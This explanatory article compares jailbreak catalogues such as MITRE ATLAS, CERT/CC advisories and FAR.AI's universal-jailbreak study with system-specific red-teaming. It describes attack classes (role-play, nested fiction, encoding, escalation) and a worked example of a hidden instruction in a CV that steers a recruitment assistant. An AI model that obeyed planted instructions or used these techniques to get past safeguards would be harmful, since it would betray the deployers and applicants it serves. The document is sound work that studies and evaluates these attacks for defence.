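# Attack catalogues and system-specific red-teaming: two kinds of evidence about jailbreaks

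## Jailbreaks, deployed systems and two ways of learning about them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most of these systems run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token, or piece of text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help with making a weapon. Developers and the companies that build products on their models also add input and output filters, monitoring, and limits on tools and accounts. A user might jailbreak a system by framing a forbidden request as role-play, or by encoding it in a form that the model can still decode. Role-play and encoding are attack classes, which are general methods of attack that can each be carried out with many different prompts.

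An organisation that runs an AI system can learn about jailbreaks in two ways. It can study attacks that other people have found, many of which are recorded in vulnerability catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS. These catalogues are organised records of attack classes, weaknesses or incidents from many systems. The organisation can also attack its own system and observe the results. The two methods give different kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse.

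### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

MITRE is an American non-profit that maintains several of the main security catalogues. Its entry *LLM Jailbreak* defines jailbreaks more broadly. It includes attackers who alter a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its safety mechanisms, which someone typing into a chat window cannot do. It also covers attackers who jailbreak a model to make it use a tool or take an action for them, not only to get forbidden text.

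Whether an input counts as a jailbreak depends on what the safeguard was for, and people disagree about that. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. The software developer Willison (2026) collected accounts of the episode in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*. Fable 5 had refused to review insecure code for security problems, but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code instead. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the model was working as intended.

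Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though the two often go by the same name. The attacker plants instructions in content that the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the developer or the user. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", has objected to people using it to mean jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two attacks by how the developer built the application. Prompt injection requires the developer to have joined a trusted prompt to untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking attempts to subvert the safety filters in the model itself and doesn't require this.

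The terminology has not settled. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, noted that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack", an attack by the system's own user, and uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which a third party plants the text. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, had complained that an earlier edition of NIST's report wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection.

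A jailbreak is carried out by the chatbot's user, whereas an indirect injection comes from an outsider, and NIST points out that the user is often the victim. The two can also be combined. NIST describes planted text that contains a jailbreak, so that an outsider's instructions replace the developer's. Testers therefore have to try attacks through the chat box and through everything else the system reads.

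### One request through a deployed system

Outside attackers usually face a deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and users, rather than the model alone. For example, a recruiter might ask a recruitment assistant to rank this week's applicants and email an invitation to the best three. This example expands on one in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

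The request first goes through an account check and an input filter, often a second language model that classifies messages as harmful or harmless. NIST warns that attackers can get past such filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

The application then puts its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, in front of the recruiter's message. One instruction might be to score candidates only against the listed requirements. Next, the application fetches the CVs from a database and adds them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives strangers a way to influence the model, since every applicant has written part of what it will process. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV instructing the system to approve it.

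The model receives all of this as one run of text. The developer can label the parts and train the model to prioritize some of them, but David C stresses that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The model predicts the next token from the whole text, including the hidden line.

Suppose the model's output is a command to send three emails. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. A system that loops in this way is an agent. If the hidden line has taken effect, the wrong candidate gets an invitation, and an assistant with wider permissions could do much more harm. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can steer the model can do whatever its tools allow. An output filter may still check what leaves the system, and a log may record it, but a filter that looks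 for dangerous text is unlikely to stop a polite email about an interview.

A test of the model alone leaves out most of the deployed system, so it can make that system look safer or less safe than it is. A jailbreak that works on the bare model may be blocked by the input filter, and a model that refuses every harmful request in a chat window may still follow an instruction placed in a CV. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* to argue that attacks on models may not carry over to production systems, and that testers who ignore filters and databases will probably overlook important flaws. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) adds that individually safe components can interact to make an unsafe system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components.

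### Two questions and three activities

The organisation behind the recruitment assistant needs to find out which attacks are known to work on some system, and which work on the assistant now.

Knowledge of which attacks have worked on some system is public and cumulative. It is useful because an attack found on one model can work on others. NIST calls such attacks transferable, and it calls attacks that work across many separate requests universal. Some attacks are both. But the system in a published report may be an older model with no filters and no tools, so a published success gives the recruitment firm a reason to test its own assistant without showing whether the attack would work on it. The assistant may also be vulnerable to attacks that no catalogue lists, since nobody will have published an attack on the particular way this firm feeds CVs to its model.

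The answer depends on when the system is tested as much as on which system it is. NIST notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and that the assessment may change when somebody develops a new attack or the model's capabilities improve. The firm can also change the answer by giving the assistant a new tool or rewriting the system prompt.

Reading an attack catalogue is one of three activities that people confuse. A security team that has gone through every entry and marked the ones that sound relevant has learned about other people's systems and made an informed guess about its own. This can be worthwhile, but the team has no test results to report.

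Catalogue-based testing means running attacks from a catalogue against one's own system. It produces evidence about how that system responds to those attacks. The attacks are usually static, meaning they are fixed before the test begins and don't change in response to the target.

In bespoke red-teaming, people (or programs working for them) design attacks for one particular system and revise them based on how it responds. An attack revised repeatedly in this way is called an adaptive attack. A red-teamer who sees the recruitment assistant ignore a hidden line in a CV would try a different wording, then a different place in the document, then perhaps a cover letter. The boundary with catalogue-based testing is blurred, because a tester who starts reworking a catalogue entry after each refusal has begun red-teaming.

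Mixing up the last two can make a defence look safer than it is. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Against one of these, Model Armor, static attacks never succeeded, but automated adaptive attacks succeeded 90% of the time. A team that had run only the static attacks and called it red-teaming would have reported no successful attacks.

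### The precedent in software security

Software security has long divided its work along similar lines. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. Scanners check an organisation's machines for known flaws, often by comparing version numbers with the list. Penetration testers go further and try to break in. They can model their behaviour on that of real intruders using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used knowledge base of how attackers operate. Financial authorities have taken this furthest with threat-led testing. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme and the European TIBER-EU framework, specialists first gather intelligence on who is likely to attack a given bank and how, and testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems.

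Software security also has to distinguish attacks that work somewhere from attacks that work on a particular system. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that 50,000 to 70,000 new CVE entries are expected in 2026, far more than any security team could treat as equally urgent. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean greater risk, and that which ones matter depends on exploitability, exposure and the organisation's circumstances. Cybersecurity Dive quoted a speaker at the DEF CON hacker conference as saying that even the vulnerabilities that matter "don't all matter at the same level for you and your organization". Partly for this reason, CVE Program guidance recommends that entries record the configurations and deployment conditions under which a flaw applies.

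Parts of an AI system fit this scheme well. For example, a record in GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task tracker). The record lists the exact releases affected, so an administrator can tell that version 17.8.1 has the flaw and 17.8.2 does not. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, its AI working group thinks most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Where issues do arise in applications, the existing system for cataloguing software flaws can handle much of the work of tracking them.

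It does much worse with jailbreaks of the model itself. A typical software flaw is a specific mistake in code, which a programmer can find and correct, but a jailbreak exploits learned behaviour. NIST describes two ways to do this. The attacker can set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, or can use a form of input, such as an encoding or a less common language, that the model learned to understand but that its safety training did not cover. Neither case involves a faulty line of code that could be replaced. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, and that researchers have worked for over a decade on images altered to fool classifiers with little progress. The difference from conventional security is large but still one of degree because, as they concede, conventional security also has unpatchable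 problems, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors.

NIST likens the root of many LLM vulnerabilities to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C considers this comparison dangerous. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which tell the database in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database can never execute it. An LLM has no equivalent, because internally it has only tokens. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and that organisations should treat it as a risk that remains. NIST similarly suggests designing applications on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. David C is writing about prompt injection, but his reasoning seems to extend to jailbreaks, because a model's refusals are also learned tendencies rather than fixed rules.

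A model's tendency to refuse also fails only some of the time, so the same prompt can be refused on one attempt and answered on the next. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try. A tester who runs it ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker who runs it five hundred times is almost certain to succeed. This is why Willison argued in a 2023 talk that a filter that stops 99% of attacks has failed as a security measure.

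David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways. But small changes in wording can also make an attack fail. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose work Willison described in June 2026, studied attacks written to resemble the model's own privileged text. When they reworded these attacks to reduce the resemblance but keep the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

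Sinha and colleagues suggest borrowing another distinction from software, between CWE, which lists types of weakness, and CVE, which lists particular flaws in particular products. An attack class would correspond to a CWE entry and a specific implementation of it to a CVE. This helps with record-keeping, but checking for a jailbreak is still harder than checking a version number. An administrator who finds GitLab 17.8.2 on a server can rule out that flaw, whereas a tester who pastes in a published jailbreak and gets a refusal learns only how the system responded to one wording on one attempt.

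## What a catalogue of attacks records

Vulnerability catalogues contain four kinds of record: attack classes, weaknesses, incidents and individual reported jailbreaks. Each kind rests on different evidence, so readers need to know an entry's kind before deciding how much weight to give it.

### Four kinds of record

An attack-class entry describes a general method, such as role-play, and is evidence that somebody has made it work on at least one system. It usually leaves out the exact wording, the system's version and how often the attack failed. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques of this sort. It does not catalogue the level below, the specific instructions that attackers use, because these are already too numerous and change too quickly.

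A weakness entry describes the property of a system that makes an attack possible. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues identified 31 classes of weakness by going through the parts of a generative AI system, from its training data to its user interface. Engineers can use such entries to decide where to look. But a weakness can exist without anyone having exploited it, so an entry is poor evidence about what attackers are doing.

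An incident entry records something that happened to a real organisation. One example in MITRE (2023) is an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, which led to losses of over $77 million. An incident is the best evidence that an attack can do harm outside a laboratory, but one event gives little indication of how many similar attempts failed.

The last kind of record is a report of one jailbreak in named products. For example, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak nicknamed "Time Bandit". CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Reports like this come closest to showing whether an organisation's own system is affected, but they go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models.

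### One entry in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and a data file. The July 2026 file, MITRE's *ATlAS* (2026), lists jailbreaking under the name "LLM Jailbreak" and the identifier AML.T0054. The identifier matters because MITRE sometimes changes the names. In September 2025 it renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

In the entry's description, MITRE lists nine common strategies, including role-play, fiction, encoding and gradual escalation over several messages. It also covers programs that search for jailbreaks automatically and attackers who alter a model's weights. All of this comes under one identifier, AML.T0054. MITRE divides prompt injection into three sub-techniques but has none for jailbreaks, so a team that reports having tested AML.T0054 may have tried only one of the nine strategies.

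Ten of the entry's fourteen references are research papers, nine of them from 2024 or earlier. The other four are a guide to jailbreaking, a public collection of prompts, a tutorial on removing a model's refusals, and a news report about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

MITRE created the entry in October 2023 and last modified it in May 2026, but no field records when anybody last saw a particular strategy work. The "platforms" field lists "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI", which together cover nearly every product built on a language model.

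MITRE links the technique to two tactics, its term for an attacker's goals. One is privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions the attacker shouldn't have. The other is defense evasion, which MITRE defines as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software such as malware detectors. That definition fits jailbreaking awkwardly, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually trying to get past the chatbot's own refusals. The jailbreak entry doesn't link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, though many other ATLAS entries do.

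MITRE also sets the "maturity" field of AML.T0054 to "Realized". The entry has no field for the affected model or version, the number of attempts, the success rate or the severity, so nobody can use it to rule out a vulnerability the way an administrator can with the GitLab record.

### The maturity filter and monthly releases

MITRE added the maturity field in September 2025, with three levels. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and Realized if an attacker has used it against an AI system in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a filter on the ATLAS website that lets users sort techniques by these levels, to help them decide between emerging and mature threats.

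The filter is useful, but each rating applies to a whole entry. "Realized" here means that an attacker has used some jailbreak in a real incident, not that attackers have used all nine strategies. MITRE also describes encoding in a separate entry on disguising prompts, and it rates that entry only Demonstrated.

Filtering for Realized techniques can also hide attacks that have done serious damage. MITRE rates phishing with deepfakes as Feasible, the lowest level, although the entry cites an incident in which a fake video of an executive reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. This may be because Realized requires an attack on an AI system, and the victims here were people.

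Ratings can also change. In an earlier version of the jailbreak entry, MITRE described the technique differently and rated it Demonstrated. The scale has no level for a technique that no longer works, so readers can't use it to find out which attacks developers have stopped.

Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS also moved to monthly releases. MITRE had previously gone much longer between updates, with none listed between March and October 2024. The July 2026 file contains techniques added on 30 June and 31 July, which suggests MITRE is keeping to the new schedule. Cunningham and Dotter also describe a "rapid response report" for analysing major incidents soon after they happen.

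ATLAS has grown quickly as a result. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, and a copy of the May 2026 file from MITRE (2026) has 101. Many of the new entries concern agents. The count depends partly on how much effort MITRE and its partners put into writing entries, so this growth doesn't mean that AI systems became about 50% more vulnerable.

### How the main catalogues differ

Several other bodies maintain catalogues that cover jailbreaks. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of the main security risks to websites, also lists the top ten risks for language-model applications and, separately, for agentic applications. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, defines types of attack and defence. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a community project that groups reports of particular failures under broader vulnerabilities.

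| Catalogue | What it organises | Size or edition |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS (MITRE) | Attackers' goals and techniques, with case studies | 16 tactics and 101 techniques, May 2026 |
| OWASP lists | The main risks to an application | Ten risks in each list |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Types of attack and defence | March 2025 edition |
| AVID | Reports of failures, grouped by vulnerability | Open-ended database |
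| Cisco's framework (Chang and colleagues) | Attackers' objectives and techniques, and harmful content | 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 content categories, December 2025 |
| RAND's report (Alhajjar and colleagues) | Weaknesses in the parts of an AI system | 31 classes, July 2026 |

The sizes of these catalogues are not comparable. OWASP's ten risks are broad because its lists are meant to give a development team a starting point. ATLAS is more useful for tracing an attack through several stages, and NIST for agreeing on terms. A team could reasonably use all three and learn about no more attacks than from one, since the same jailbreak can appear in each under a different name.

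Chang and colleagues argue that the older catalogues leave important gaps. They compared ATLAS, OWASP, NIST and industry guidance with Cisco's own framework on seven dimensions, and gave Cisco's framework full marks on every one. The assessment isn't independent, and part of it looks out of date, because they marked ATLAS as not covering agents and tools in December 2025, although MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents that September.

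The criticism about harmful content seems stronger. ATLAS describes ways to get a model to produce forbidden output, but a tester also has to decide which forbidden output to ask for. Cisco's 25 content categories help with that decision, as do taxonomies made for testing, such as those of FAR.AI and MLCommons.

Alhajjar and colleagues consider the existing catalogues of attackers' behaviour valuable, but organise their own framework around weaknesses in the systems. Many of these weaknesses come from how models learn and may persist from one version to the next. Developers can only partly patch many of them. Cataloguing weaknesses is difficult in practice because nobody has settled what should count as an AI vulnerability. The RAND researchers recommend that standards bodies establish criteria for cataloguing vulnerabilities.

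### How entries get in, and what stays out

Catalogues draw their attacks mainly from research papers, bounty reports, incidents and online forums. Each source is more likely to include some attacks than others.

Researchers favour attacks that are convenient to study. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 34 published attacks into seven types. Three types account for 23 of the attacks: those that use signals such as a model's output probabilities, those built on human-designed strategies of persuasion or framing, and those that use another language model to write the prompts. Xu and colleagues say these types dominate because they are effective, general and easy to carry out. Those qualities give attackers a reason to like them too, but they also mean that a type may be rarely published only because it takes more work to investigate.

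Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme pays people to report jailbreaks. Reporters and vendors often keep the details of an attack private while the vendor works on a fix. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) appeared on 25 April, fifty days after CERT/CC first notified vendors. During those weeks, an organisation could not have learned of these attacks from public catalogues, even if attackers had already found them.

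Incidents enter a catalogue only if someone notices the attack and is willing to report it. MITRE encourages reporting by offering protected or anonymised channels, but outside readers may then be unable to check what happened. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organisations for contributing to the latest phase of work on ATLAS, including five banks but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. ATLAS may therefore reflect the concerns of companies that deploy AI more than those of the companies that train the largest models.

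Forum monitoring can find attacks before researchers write about them. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a threat-intelligence company, described this work in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. He found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and use X mainly for promotion, though he called his view of X's role partly subjective. This kind of monitoring over-represents people who advertise, because it can't detect an attacker who keeps a working jailbreak quiet.

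Chat models are over-represented because anyone can open a chat window and try to jailbreak one. Most of the attacks that Xu and colleagues surveyed need only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. They also define success by whether the model's response fulfils a harmful request. That definition works less well for a recruitment assistant that invites the wrong candidate to an interview than for a chatbot asked for weapon instructions. The recent additions to ATLAS correct some of this imbalance, but they can't cover one company's private combination of prompts, databases and tools.

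Failed attacks are probably the largest omission. A researcher who tries a known jailbreak on twenty systems and gets twenty refusals usually has nothing to submit. A catalogue entry that records successes against eight systems would therefore look the same whether testers tried the attack on eight systems or eighty, though the success rate would be 100% in the first case and 10% in the second.

### One jailbreak in eight products

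The April 2025 CERT/CC advisory, which covers two jailbreaks, shows what a catalogue can record about them. One, nicknamed "Inception", places a fictional scenario inside another. The advisory lists it as affecting ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. The other starts by asking the model how it should not respond to a request, and the advisory lists the same products for it except Meta AI.

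CERT/CC reported that the attacks worked across products with almost identical wording, and took this as a sign of a systemic weakness. Success against several products is more informative than success against one. If eight companies train their models separately and one attack works on all of them, its success probably doesn't depend on one company's mistake. But the eight results are not fully independent, because Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, for example, and the companies use similar training methods.

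CERT/CC's text lists DeepSeek among the products affected by Inception, but its vendor table marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the same jailbreak. DeepSeek's statement helps explain the discrepancy. The company accepted that the report described a jailbreak, but considered it a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC and DeepSeek therefore seem to have broadly agreed on what happened but disagreed about whether it counted as a vulnerability.

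The table marks the other vendors as "Unknown" and contains no statements from them, yet the advisory's text says that various affected vendors have provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Both could be true if vendors replied through another channel, but a reader can't tell which products changed or when. The advisory also gives no model versions or success rates. An organisation using one of these services would learn that the service was vulnerable in early 2025, but would have to run its own test to find out whether it still is.

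A software flaw can also affect many products at once, usually because they all include the same faulty library. The library's maintainers then fix it, and each vendor installs the new version. These jailbreaks involved no shared library that could be replaced, so each company had to change its own model or filters, and a fix that worked for one company might not work for another.

### When a reworded attack is a new entry

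The advisory also raises the question of when two jailbreaks count as the same. Software security has a workable way to tell flaws apart. A CVE record identifies a flaw by the product, the affected versions and the coding mistake, and flaws that developers can fix independently generally get separate identifiers under the CVE rules. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code, so a catalogue has to identify it some other way.

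Recording each attack by its exact wording would be the most precise choice, but it would produce an enormous number of entries, because changing a comma would create a new jailbreak. Chang and colleagues avoid this by not counting specific instructions.

CERT/CC identified Time Bandit by its central idea. An attacker can start it through ChatGPT's search function or by prompting the model directly, but always has to ask about a particular period in history. Identifying an attack by its idea makes sense to human readers, who can recognise the idea in different words, but it is a worse guide to whether the attack will work. In the experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell described earlier, rewording attacks without changing their meaning made them much less likely to succeed.

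Attacks can also share ideas. MITRE already lists fiction as a jailbreak strategy, so Inception would not need a new technique entry in ATLAS. Xu and colleagues include a 2023 attack called DeepInception in their survey. CERT/CC's advisory doesn't mention DeepInception or specify whether the person who reported Inception had found a new attack or a new version of an old one.

Xu and colleagues classify attacks by mechanism, the way they get past a model's safeguards. This should be the most helpful approach for developers, since two attacks that succeed equally often may exploit different weaknesses and need different defences. But many attacks use more than one mechanism, so Xu and colleagues have to choose the dominant one, and other experts may choose differently. For example, MITRE cites AutoDAN as an attack that automates manual strategies, and contrasts it with attacks that optimise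 a string of tokens directly. Xu and colleagues put AutoDAN in the same class as the best-known token-optimising attack.

A catalogue could reasonably borrow a rule from the CVE system and create a new entry when a defence that stops the old attack fails to stop the new one. A reworded prompt that the same filter blocks would then be another instance of an existing entry. This rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks because the same two prompts could count as one jailbreak under one developer's defence and two under another's. A filter that searches for particular phrases might miss every rewording, while retraining the model might stop a whole family of attacks, or stop some of them on some attempts.

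A jailbreak seems to have an identity, but a looser one than a software flaw has. The boundaries between catalogue entries are therefore best treated as editorial decisions made for some purpose. Someone checking whether an old failure has returned needs the original wording, while someone looking for related failures needs the idea or mechanism and will probably have to write new prompts.

### What an entry implies about an untested system

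A catalogue entry for an attack is a good reason to test for it, but much weaker evidence that it will work on any particular system. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried known jailbreak strategies on a range of generative AI products. Storytelling was particularly effective, while the once-famous "do anything now" prompts worked less often than they used to. An attack that makes a model repeat a token until it leaks training data still worked on one application, but failed on most of the others. A catalogue could list all three attacks without recording how well each one works.

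Bayes' theorem can make the inference more precise. Suppose the recruitment firm from the previous section thinks there is a 30% chance that its assistant is vulnerable to some attack class. Suppose also that a catalogue would list the class 90% of the time if the assistant were vulnerable, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because catalogues keep old attacks and attacks on other systems. With these invented figures, finding the class in the catalogue should raise the firm's estimate from 30% to about 39%. If the catalogue would have listed the class either way, finding it there should not change the estimate.

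A recent report of success against the same model, through the same kind of input, is much stronger evidence that an attack will work on the firm's system than an old report about a different chatbot. Success against several independently trained models is also a good sign that an attack will transfer. Severity is a separate question, because a jailbreak can work reliably and still achieve very little.

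The firm also can't assume that a newer model will be safer than the one in the entry. The security company SplxAI found that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor, GPT-4o, to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse given the same system prompt, according to The Hacker News. An organisation that had tested GPT-4o and then upgraded would have had good test results only for the model it had replaced.

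The absence of an entry is weaker evidence still. It may mean that an attack doesn't work, but also that nobody has tried it, that a vendor is still fixing the problem, or that the attacker has kept it secret. For an unusual part of the recruitment assistant, such as the way it combines CVs with interviewers' notes, the firm should expect to find no entry whether or not the assistant is vulnerable.

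## Testing a system with attacks from a catalogue

The recruitment firm has to design its own tests, because an entry like MITRE's doesn't include a harmful request or a way to tell whether the attack worked. Two competent teams could start from the same entry, choose these differently, and report very different success rates.

### From a catalogue entry to a success rate

The first step is to choose attack classes that somebody could use against this system. Job applicants can write CVs and cover letters but can't chat with the assistant, so the firm should test whether role-play or encoding works from inside a document. Recruiters can hold long conversations with it, so gradual escalation over several messages is worth testing too.

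The firm then has to turn each class into actual prompts. The quickest way is to copy prompts that people have posted online, but this tends to understate how exposed the system is. In the non-profit FAR.AI's study *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected verbatim public prompts to work less well because developers patch attacks that circulate widely. A refusal may therefore only show that the developer has already seen that prompt. The researchers instead took mechanisms from public sources and, in most cases, wrote their own version of each one. Since rewording can also disable an attack, a tester should try several versions before concluding that a mechanism fails.

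The firm also needs harmful requests to use with the attacks, such as asking the assistant to reveal another applicant's home address or to rank candidates by age. It should first make each request without an attack, because a jailbreak has nothing to bypass if the assistant already complies. Testers often get this step wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of jailbreaks and found that many were innocuous. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category and presented them as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

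The firm should send the attacks through the whole assistant, including its filters and tools, and record the version and settings. It should send each attack more than once. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that success rates could fall by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed on more than one attempt. Whether the firm should count an attack that works once in ten tries depends on the attacker, because a malicious recruiter can keep retrying but an applicant submits a CV only once.

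Next, a judge has to decide which attempts succeeded. This is easy when the attack is meant to trigger an action, because the firm can check its logs to see whether an invitation went out. It is much harder when the attack is meant to produce forbidden text, since a response can open with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway, or sound cooperative but contain nothing useful. Most large tests use another language model as the judge, which sometimes counts a harmless response as a successful attack (a false positive) or misses a successful one (a false negative).

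The last step is to report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that the judge counted as successful. A rate of "12%" is close to meaningless without those conditions. The firm can check the result again after a repair if it is recorded as "six of 50 CVs, one attempt each, against the version of 3 October, judged from the email log".

### What scanners automate

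Open-source tools can do much of this work. NVIDIA hosts one of them, garak, which scans language models for vulnerabilities. Its probes send attacks, and its detectors check the outputs for signs of failure. According to *garak* (2024), a paper describing the tool, a probe can send thousands of prompts in one run, and users can connect the scanner to many kinds of model or to their own application. They can also set how many responses garak collects for each prompt and the threshold at which a response counts as a failure.

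Microsoft's equivalent is PyRIT. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, a scan runs a "scenario" against a target system. A scenario packages attack strategies, a set of requests and a scoring method for reuse. PyRIT also includes converters, which turn a prompt into another form of text or into audio, images or video, and a database for storing the conversations and scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that the tool moved Microsoft's red team from fully manual probing to manual work supported by automation. Testing at scale also helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs.

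A scanner's built-in prompts are public, and the garak paper warns that well-protected models may detect some or all of them. Both tools can go beyond a fixed list, since garak can generate new attack strings and PyRIT can run multi-turn attacks. But the firm still has to decide what the attacks should ask for and which parts of the assistant to test.

### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

Timm and colleagues carried out one of the largest published tests of this kind in June and July 2026. They tested four flagship models: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They wanted to know how easily someone could find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, plus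 cyber attacks.

The researchers broke published jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which they call primitives. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as presenting it as the missing part of a fictitious technical document. Another 21 are additions that strengthen an attack, such as a claim of authority. The rest are 17 transformations, which change the form of the text, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. The researchers estimated that the primitives can form more than 100 million combinations, or variants, even with limits on which ones can go together.

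They ran 1,500 of these variants against each model. A program made 1,000 of them by combining the primitives at random. An experienced red-teamer put together the other 500, which were still static, by choosing primitives that tend to work in practice without tailoring the attacks to any particular model.

Each attack had to work with many different requests. The full set contained 360, with 72 in each domain. Half were technical requests that are harmful even without any stated intent, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half had a plainly harmful purpose. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. In each domain, they first tried an attack on eight requests. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72.

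| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance greatly increased the share of universal attacks found in vulnerable models. For Grok, the share rose from about 6% of random attacks to 77% of expert-guided ones, and for Gemini it rose from about 2% to 46%. Random and expert-guided attacks tended to succeed against the same models and domains. A team that runs a catalogue's attacks in arbitrary combinations could therefore rank the models correctly and still badly underestimate what a practised attacker would achieve.

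A newer version wasn't always safer. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the older Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four domains.

The researchers tested the models through each company's API, the interface that developers use. Companies can block requests there before the model responds, so the test covered any such filters as well as the models' own refusals. When the researchers made the harmful requests plainly, Anthropic's API blocked all of them. Google's and SpaceXAI's blocked most of the biological requests but far fewer in most other domains, and biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for either company. The filters are a likely reason, though the researchers didn't test the models without them. They also didn't test agents or any application built on the models,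 so the results give little evidence of whether a hidden line in a CV would work on the recruitment assistant.

#### What the dollar figures mean

The cost estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and picks attacks at random. The attacker tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimated cost is roughly the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts needed per attack and the number of attacks tried before finding a universal one. The researchers raised the estimate when the successful attacks were near-duplicates, because ten variations on one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks.

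These assumptions change the amounts a lot but not the ranking. If the attacker skips the quick screen, the estimates for Grok rise from $102–$206 per domain to $719–$954, excluding biology, but Grok is still the cheapest to break. An attacker without FAR.AI's software would face different costs, which the researchers did not estimate.

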